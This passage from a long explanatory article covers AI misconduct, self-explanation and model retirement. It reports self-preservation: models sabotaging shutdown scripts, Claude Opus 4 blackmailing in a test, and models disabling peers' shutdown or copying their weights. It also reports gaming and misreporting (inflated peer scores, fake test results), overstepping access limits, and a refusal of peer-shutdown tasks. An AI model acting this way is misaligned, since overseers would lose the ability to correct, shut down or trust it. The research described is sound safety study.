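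Claude's accounts also helped the investigation. Another model acknowledged its biased reasoning when asked, and Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly noted in its reasoning that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But its investigators could ask the same question many times, vary the wording and compare the answers with the model's actions, while Lemkin had one conversation and an urgent problem.

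### A false police tip in unread transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious cases, in which Claude models exploited a flaw in a server, got around access restrictions and fees, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

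Claude submitted the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October (8 October, according to Anthropic). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police said they had not known about the tip until then. Their system had marked it as spam, and no detective ever saw it.

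No published account suggests that Claude's description of its own conduct caused the delay. The tip was a fluent falsehood about a murder, but Claude did not mislead anyone about having sent it. The test transcript recorded the submission from the start, but Anthropic had not yet read it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company's review began in July with cybersecurity tests and reached other kinds later. A program that filled in forms without commentary could have gone unnoticed for just as long. Rijo also notes that Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts it reviewed or how many incidents it found, so outsiders can't tell how common such actions are.

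Anthropic was more cautious this time about what Claude intended. It wrote that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and that Anthropic's view might change. But in other cases it said Claude submitted forms while "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page". If the only evidence for that expectation is Claude's own reasoning, the claim needs the same checks as the one about the simulation.

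### Training models to admit misconduct

Developers may be able to train models to give more honest accounts. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each appearing twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. In both cases, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The training data contained nothing about secret plans.

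The experimenters then gave the model longer jobs with a hidden objective and orders to keep it secret. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors to a conference, but only on American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. The ordinary version of GPT-4.1 always denied having one, while the trained version nearly always admitted it.

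Li and colleagues summarise this with an F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that a test finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. With equal numbers of runs with and without a hidden objective, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + f},$$

where *R* is the share of hidden objectives the model admits and *f* is the share of innocent runs in which it falsely confesses. The trained model scored 0.98 on average and the ordinary one 0. Since false confessions occurred in 0 to 1% of innocent runs, the trained model must have admitted about 96 or 97% of its hidden objectives. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the ordinary model.

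The wording of the questions also affected how much the model admitted. It admitted less when asked whether it had done harm, possibly because its earlier training had made it averse to calling itself harmful. It also denied more when the experimenters skipped the opening multiple-choice question and asked directly what its secret objective was. In one of the four tasks, it revealed fewer details when given an innocent cover story. The training did not make it less likely to carry out the hidden objective or to evade a monitor.

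Even with these confessions, an investigator would still need logs or other records to find out what the trained model had done, because it admitted to its secret instructions whether or not it had managed to carry them out. It could also still read those instructions when it answered, which makes them much easier to report than the cause of a mistake.

Li and colleagues cite the Replit incident as a case of an agent lying about a deletion when questioned. But in the messages that Tom's Hardware quotes, the agent admitted the deletion and even exaggerated it. Training like theirs might have helped Lemkin uncover the fake test results, if he had asked about them. It probably would not have corrected the statement about the rollback, because an honest model can still be wrong about a recovery tool it has no information about.

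## GPT-4o: a rollback, a restoration and a retirement

The Replit agent's false statement about its rollback misled one customer for less than two days, whereas GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. In April 2025 OpenAI corrected a serious fault in GPT-4o within days. In August it removed the model from ChatGPT, but users protested and it restored the model for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protest apparently kept the model in use there about six months longer than the company had planned. If users defended GPT-4o because it explained itself well, this would be strong evidence that self-explanations make systems harder to retire.

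| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI released it |
| 24–25 April 2025 | An update made it much more flattering |
| 28–29 April 2025 | OpenAI rolled the update back |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT, and most users lost access |
| Within days | Paying users got it back |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announced its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | The retirement took effect |
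| 14 January 2027 | Its last two standard versions are due to shut down for developers |

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 451 days between GPT-4o's release and its replacement as the default, the longest run of any model in a comparison that excludes the original ChatGPT model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February, it let business and education customers keep using the model until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers set up for a particular purpose.

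### The flattering update of April 2025

The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring the responses on several measures, and adjusting the models to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a measure based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

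Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and the group seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it at this stage, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of the positive reactions from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

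The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers are no better. The explanations in the reading experiments had a similar effect when they led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

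OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The first fix came on the fourth day, and the rollback was complete on about the sixth.

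User feedback had helped get the update released, and it then helped expose the fault. One likely reason is that a rating usually covers a single reply, while flattery becomes obvious over many. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI did not mention the testers' unease in that first account, from 29 April. Three days later, it disclosed the unease and its decision to release the update anyway. Both accounts come from the company that made the mistake, but the second contains enough embarrassing detail to be fairly credible.

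OpenAI rolled back the update despite its fluency. Any user could see the fault in the text itself, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on the new version in a weekend. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached a great many people.

### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

People had used GPT-4o for more than a year when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and many objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X, which 381 accounts made with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August.

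About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and about 6% did both. These are shares of all the posts, 59% of which fitted none of Lai's ten categories. Among the 611 that fitted at least one, about two thirds expressed attachment. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another had relied on GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

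Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these separate grievances into a collective protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The two groups showed no clear difference in expressions of grief and attachment. But the difference in rights language depends on 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also talked about rights. Of the 41 posts that mentioned the loss of choice explicitly but less strongly, 14.6% used the language of rights, about the same as in posts that didn't mention it.

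Complaining about being forced into something is close to complaining about rights, so Lai's two measures partly overlap. Lai presents the link between them as an association, but goes further in the paper's summary and calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst". That claim is still plausible, because OpenAI calmed the first wave of protest by letting subscribers choose GPT-4o again, without withdrawing GPT-5.

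Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing a change to it. The table shows how many of these posts gave each reason, and a post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
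| Conversational style or quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

Wu also classified the demands users made in 27,560 posts. In 46.3% of them, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, slightly more than the 42.1% in which they asked for GPT-4o itself. In another 20.8%, they objected to changes in how the model behaved. Some of this anger concerned a system OpenAI introduced in September 2025, which could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Only 1.1% of the posts asked for compensation or similar redress.

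GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, classified the posts. Wu has so far checked its coding of reasons on 200 posts against four other models and one person, and found reasonable agreement on the main categories. Wu has not yet checked its coding of demands in the same way, so those percentages are less certain.

### Users' case for keeping it

Most of these are good reasons. People who depended on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built routines around its responses, and a model with better test scores doesn't necessarily fit them. One protester told OpenAI, "I don't care if your new model is smarter". A user's own judgment is a better guide than any benchmark to whether a model is pleasant to talk to or useful for developing a story.

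OpenAI accepted part of this case. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to switch models for uses such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with improved personalities and controls for ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

Users also had grounds to complain about the short notice. According to TechBriefly (2026), which misdates the August removal to 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired GPT-4o. In January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. That May, it announced 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

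OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. Free users did not regain access when OpenAI restored it in August, and OpenAI does not say whether it counted them in the total. Anyone who kept GPT-5.2 only because it was the default would also have looked satisfied with it.

### A test of the missing empathy

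Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, producing 2,100 responses, and had an AI judge score each one out of 10. The table gives the averages.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
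|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, while those in the other two rows are statistically clear. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handle risk for a loss of empathy.

The evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion. Keeman and Keeman used the models through OpenAI's API with a short neutral instruction, so the models had none of the shared history that users missed. A model could score nearly nine points for empathy and still seem unfamiliar to someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than GPT-5, the one that replaced GPT-4o for most users. The scripted user could not react to a cold reply, and all three models scored so close to the maximum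 that a real difference might not have shown up. The AI judge came from the first author's company, and the study did not compare its scores with those of human experts.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users loved GPT-4o in particular because its uneven performance produced unusually memorable moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it has no comparable following. They attribute this to how few people used o4-mini for ordinary conversation. They may be right, but they did not measure how memorable any of the responses were.

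The results on crises are more relevant to whether GPT-4o was faulty. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. These figures come from five runs per model. Across all the conversations, empathy scores stayed high even in the stages where the models handled risk worst. A model can therefore reply warmly and still miss a sign of danger, and a user in distress would find it hard to notice the omission.

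GPT-4o was better in other ways. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. Even these measures partly supported users who felt that its successors were worse.

OpenAI did not call GPT-4o unsafe when it announced the retirement. But Wu cites an August 2025 statement in which OpenAI said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by, among other things, reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". If that reliance was a fault, OpenAI already knew about it and still offered GPT-4o to subscribers for almost six more months. The delay would then have come from deciding to act on a known fault, in large part because users wanted to keep the model.

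### What self-explanations had to do with it

None of the six main reasons in Wu's study concerns how GPT-4o explained its answers or conduct. Posts that praised its explanations might be among the 1.6% with other reasons, but they could also have been counted under trust or conversational style, so their share could exceed 1.6%. Wu also studied only the reasons people gave in public, and someone may trust a model because of its explanations without realising it.

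Of the users Lai quotes, the one who comes closest to discussing self-explanation accused GPT-5 of "consistently deflecting blame". This user apparently disliked how the model explained its own behaviour.

Fluent explanations do not seem to be enough to make users fight for a model. GPT-5 also explains its answers in fluent prose, yet the protesters rejected it. OpenAI retired o4-mini, a reasoning model, on the same day as GPT-4o. If people defended models for explaining themselves, o4-mini should have had defenders too, but OpenAI's announcement singled out only GPT-4o as needing special explanation. This comparison is far from perfect, because many more people had used GPT-4o. Fluent explanations could also still have strengthened an attachment that had other causes.

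Fluency in a broader sense did matter, because people became attached to GPT-4o through the way it wrote. A program that returned only a credit score could not have inspired the attachment that Rui did. But a comforting reply isn't necessarily a self-explanation. The case shows that a conversational system can win defenders through warmth and familiarity, which is different from hiding an error behind a persuasive rationale.

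GPT-4o could also have helped the protest by writing some of the protesters' posts and petitions. Neither Lai nor Wu reports how often this happened. Their methods would probably have missed much of it, since a post that GPT-4o drafted looks like any other, and Wu did not code the contents of screenshots, a common way to share a chatbot's replies. Wu does describe one public use of the model's words about its own retirement, but OpenAI arranged it. During the launch of GPT-5, the presenters asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

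Some critics think the movement to keep GPT-4o was itself a warning sign. VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it shaped them into resisting its retirement. This could happen without any plan on the model's part, because training on users' approval, as in the April update, can favour whatever makes them come back. But people also defend products that are good for them, and a protest looks much the same in either case. Treating users' arguments as symptoms of the model's influence would also rule out any valid reason they might give for keeping it. Unlike a record of posts, experiments in which people must decide whether to switch a machine off can separate the effect of its pleas from that of its usefulness.

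### Reactions to later retirements

OpenAI has since retired other models more quickly, and users have continued to object. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, less than six months after its launch. *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes many users commenting immediately. The article's main objection is that newer models tend to produce more text while reasoning and so cost more to use. It also expresses concern for engineers who had built the model into their coding tools.

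GPT-5.6 is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans of the model consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, and quotes the reaction "this is painful". Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) also reports protests on X from users losing their favourite model.

This seems milder than the reaction to losing GPT-4o, which led to a reversal within days and a campaign that lasted months. But neither report gives the number of posts or of people posting, and both appeared about a month before the retirement date. The Keep4o campaign was most active around GPT-4o's final retirement, so protests over GPT-5.6 could still grow.

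If the reaction to GPT-5.6's retirement stays mild, self-explanation is unlikely to be why it was milder than the reaction to GPT-4o's, because both models explain themselves fluently. GPT-5.6's users had much less time to get used to their model. They also had about a month's notice and could already try the replacement, whereas GPT-4o's users got no warning in August 2025.

Hashtag studies can't show how common these feelings are. Most people who post under #keep4o already want to keep the model, and those who barely noticed its removal have no reason to join in. A few enthusiasts can also write a large share of the posts. In Wu's sample, 6,270 accounts wrote an average of almost ten posts each, and Lai's 381 accounts wrote about four each in nine days.

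These samples also leave out most of the people who were still using GPT-4o. If 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had chosen the model, that would have been 500,000 people, about 80 times the number of accounts in Wu's sample. The comparison is rough because the 0.1% refers to daily choices nine months later. Little is known about the quieter users. Some may have been just as attached as the protesters, while others may have chosen GPT-4o once and never changed the setting.

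Developers whose software sends requests to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API have kept the model longest, and they are also easy to miss in a study of public protest. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two standard versions in the API on 14 January 2027, eleven months after ChatGPT users lost the model. Some transcription models that carry the GPT-4o name will run until late February. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

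This would not have restored the GPT-4o the protesters knew. OpenAI withdrew the version used in ChatGPT from the API on 17 February 2026, and Wu found that the company had not kept the later form of that model as a fixed version. The two remaining versions date from August and November 2024.

OpenAI gave only three months' notice of the January shutdown, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice. The article advises website owners to check any AI feature they set up in 2024 or 2025 and have not touched since. Some of these features may depend on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini without their owners remembering.

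## People and models facing an order to switch an AI off

Long before the protests over GPT-4o, two teams used talking robots to test how a machine's behaviour affects people's willingness to switch it off.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with a cat-like robot called iCat. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions, and it either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on. Participants had to switch it off by turning a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it stopped.

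The table shows the average number of seconds between the order and the moment the dial reached "off".

| | Less agreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 | 34.5 |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the intelligent, agreeable robot as the one that was neither, but they all did it. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* says that an observing scientist forced them to, whereas the original paper says they were alone with the robot and could have left it on. Some argued with the robot first. Public radio station KAZU (2013) quotes Bartneck's recollection of what they said, including "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

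The results cover only 38 of the 49 participants, mainly because a software error had made the game too easy for the first seven. Only eight people met the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their times varied widely, so the threefold difference is a rough figure. Because the robot begged in every condition, the experiment can't show what the begging achieved. There is a small clue about faulty machines in how people treated the robots that played badly. They switched these robots off after about 15 seconds on average, despite the begging, compared with 25 for the robots that played well. This difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048).

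### The robot that said it was scared

In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot's social behavior and its plea to stay on discourage people from switching it off. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao either joked and talked about its tastes or kept to the task. Participants then heard over a loudspeaker that the computer needed time to save the data, followed by "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half of them, Nao cried out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not become light again.

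Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the Nao robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea, a difference of 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 13 to 42). Those who switched it off waited 10.0 seconds on average after the plea, compared with 4.7 seconds when it said nothing. The delays hardly matter in practice, but the refusals do, because a single spoken line stopped almost a third of these people from switching off a machine.

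Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will (people could give more than one reason). Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. They had known the robot for ten minutes, and the friendlier conversation did not make people significantly more likely to leave it on. Months of conversation, as with GPT-4o, could have a different effect.

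People hesitated longest when Nao pleaded after a businesslike conversation (14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 after a friendly one). Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a previously unemotional machine confused people. This may be right, but times in that group varied so much that a few very slow participants could account for much of the average. People with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about as long whether or not Nao objected. If the same holds for AI systems, a plea would have least effect on people who already dislike the system.

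None of Bartneck and colleagues' participants refused, although their robot also begged. One likely reason is that they had been ordered to switch it off, while Nao's users were only told they could if they liked. The robots, the pleas and the threatened loss of memory also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The effect of an order would be worth testing directly, because an employee who shuts down a company's system usually has instructions, while a customer deciding whether to keep a chatbot does not.

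### Pleas and explanations

Both robots appealed to sympathy. Neither claimed to be good at its work, and leaving either one on harmed nobody. A faulty system that argued its outputs were sound would appeal to the listener's judgement instead. In the bank example, a manager who wanted to withdraw the scoring program would read that its loan refusals reflected careful lending. Someone might ignore a frightened robot but be convinced by that argument, or the reverse, so the 13 refusals to switch a robot off can't be used to estimate how many faulty systems would stay in use because of their explanations.

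Researchers do not yet seem to have repeated either experiment with a language model, but there is some related work. *It was Tragic* (2025) found that people interpreted even a robot's standard turn-off movement in dramatically negative terms. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed online communities of people with AI companions and found that those who saw their companion as more human tended to grieve more when it was discontinued. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Neither study asked anyone to judge whether to retire a faulty system.

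### Models that disabled a shutdown script

AI systems can also resist being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the full study, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem, and partway through they were told that running it again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

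The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

These models relied on actions and did not have to persuade anyone. An agent that never explained itself could have done the same with access to the script. A shutdown mechanism that the models could not reach would have worked regardless of what they wrote.

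Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why models behave this way, using a close copy of Palisade's test. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately took the action that would trigger the shutdown, in 1,000 runs of each version of the test.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| To finish the maths problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
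| To allow a shutdown if a warning appeared | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted any action other than compliance as non-compliance, including handing in the answers early, so the 93% of runs in which Gemini did not comply were not necessarily all sabotage. In some runs of the second version, Gemini did try to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance in 500 runs each with o3 and o4-mini. No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and none in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

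Google DeepMind concludes that the models were trying to finish an assigned task under ambiguous instructions, and that the test gives little evidence of a wish to survive. In 89% of the non-compliant runs in the second version, Gemini also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore be an attempt to solve a perceived puzzle.

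One commenter on the post accepted the results but disputed the interpretation. The commenter argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is reasoning in just the way that worries safety researchers, since staying on helps with almost any task, and that the clearer instructions may have outweighed that reasoning. A reply argued that protecting one assigned task was enough to explain the data, without a general tendency towards self-preservation.

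This dispute matters little to someone trying to stop a faulty agent mid-job, because the agent may keep going either way. It matters more for retirement, which an owner can usually schedule between jobs. All three models in Google DeepMind's test complied every time once they had finished the problems.

Thorstad thinks Palisade's results provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, partly because they come from a single task in which continuing did no significant harm. He also points out that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4, and that Google DeepMind's instructions eliminated the resistance. But Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so its result doesn't show that those instructions would have worked on that model.

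### Blackmail by Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had the model play an assistant at a fictional firm in what became the company's best-known shutdown test. Emails showed that another AI would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that the testers prompted the model to consider long-term consequences and left it two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) reports that it chose blackmail 84% of the time.

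That rate comes from a scenario built to provoke the behaviour. The model's documentation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final version, though more common than in earlier models. The rate is also weak evidence about fluency. The threat was written, but its force came from the secret, so one clumsy sentence would have worked about as well as an eloquent page.

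Claude's behavior when it had other options is more relevant. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values, and strongly preferred to do so by ethical means. These were attempts to persuade people, but the people in the scenario were fictional, so the test can't show whether the arguments would have led anyone to keep the model.

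The wording of the prompts, rather than a desire to survive, may explain the blackmail. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes March 2026 research from Google DeepMind that attributed such behaviour largely to prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. Without that language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The researchers also noted that businesses almost never write prompts like those in the tests.

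Anthropic's investigation suggested that the behaviour came from what the model had learned before its safety training. *Teaching Claude why* explains that the safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, with no examples of tool use, so it did too little to discourage such behaviour in agents. Showing a model examples of resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when the examples also discussed the values at stake.

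By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail entirely in a related set of tests, in which Opus 4 had resorted to it up to 96% of the time. These results call for some caution. According to Haiku 4.5's original documentation, in a passage Willison reproduces, the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. *Teaching Claude why* adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero after training on similar scenarios, but that the model misbehaved in very different ones much more often than later models did.

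### Models that protected other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another model. They placed eight models in a fictional company, OpenBrain, where each had to evaluate another AI or manage the server that held that AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but they could read about their past dealings with the other AI.

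All eight models sometimes protected another AI from shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights to a different server in up to 97% of trials. The models protected uncooperative peers less often. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had a peer, compared with 1% without one.

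Most of these were covert actions that didn't depend on persuading anyone. But some models inflated the scores of failing peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. On a scratchpad it believed nobody was monitoring, Gemini 3 Pro even invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct. This could stop people noticing a fault, because a company that uses one AI to check another might receive a good report on a plainly failing system. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the researchers' concern that agents may be reluctant to flag failures or recommend shutdowns.

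The failing AI got this help without having to explain itself. The evaluator made up an excuse for a peer it knew only from records, whereas the small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiment accepted excuses written by the model it was checking. An AI that gave no reasons for its outputs might get the same protection, although the experimenters did not test that.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling them "unethical" and "harmful" and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. This is the study's clearest example of a model relying on words. Open refusal is easier to deal with than secret sabotage because the user can see it and carry out the shutdown some other way.

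Gemini combined the two approaches. It moved a peer's weights to another server, then defended the move when the researchers confronted it. Toback quotes its reply in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*. Gemini called the peer a high-performing asset and wrote, "I will not be the one to execute that command." It gave this defense after moving the weights, so it had not needed the defense to move them.

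Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn in April 2026 that her team did not know why models behave this way. The team's possible explanations include role-play, patterns learned from human writing, safety training that makes models too reluctant to cause harm, and a real motive to preserve other models. Google DeepMind's explanation for the blackmail does not easily fit these results, because the prompts did not stress the importance of the task. At the time, the team had not yet tested whether models would do the same for a human employee facing dismissal. If they would, a general reluctance to cause harm would explain the results better than loyalty among AIs.

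The setting was artificial, but the behaviour also appeared outside the team's own test software. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's weights when the researchers ran the scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that companies use to build agents.

Rundong Yang's separate experiment, reported in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, also found that the presence of a peer matters. Yang gave four models decisions about shutdown. When the models were deciding about themselves, mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Each model tended either to override the decision, refuse openly or comply fully. How a model responds to a shutdown, and whether it responds in words, therefore seems to depend heavily on which model it is.

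### Reasonable objections to a shutdown

None of these tests covers the most ordinary way a system could talk its owner out of retiring it. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant whether the company should replace it, and the assistant warns of disruption, wasted investment and lost knowledge. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes this behaviour in a set of definitions for AI judges. It defines shutdown avoidance as raising objections that sound practical but serve to keep an AI running. A well-behaved model considers the decision on its merits, gives its own continuity no weight and offers to help with the transition. The definition is not evidence that ordinary models avoid shutdown in this way.

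An AI's objections to being switched off are often true. If six other programs read the output of a bank's scoring system, replacing that system really is risky, and a good adviser would mention it. A single reply may therefore not show whether the model is giving sound advice or protecting itself. Researchers could give a model the same facts many times and change only whether the system under threat is the model itself, another AI or an old spreadsheet. If the model rated the risks much higher in its own case, that would be evidence of bias. A further experiment could measure whether its arguments change what managers decide.

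### Interviews before retirement

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to interviewing each model when it is retired and recording any preferences it expresses about how the company should develop and use future models. It also promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gives four reasons for taking retirement seriously. Some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Users lose models they value, and researchers lose the chance to study them. The fourth reason, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. Besides training models to respond better to retirement, the company hopes to make them less likely to resist by handling it in ways they find less concerning.

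Saving the weights also makes a withdrawal reversible, so people may accept it more easily. Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate to switch off a robot particularly if it would lose its memory or personality. His participants believed this would happen, whereas a retired Claude model could in principle return.

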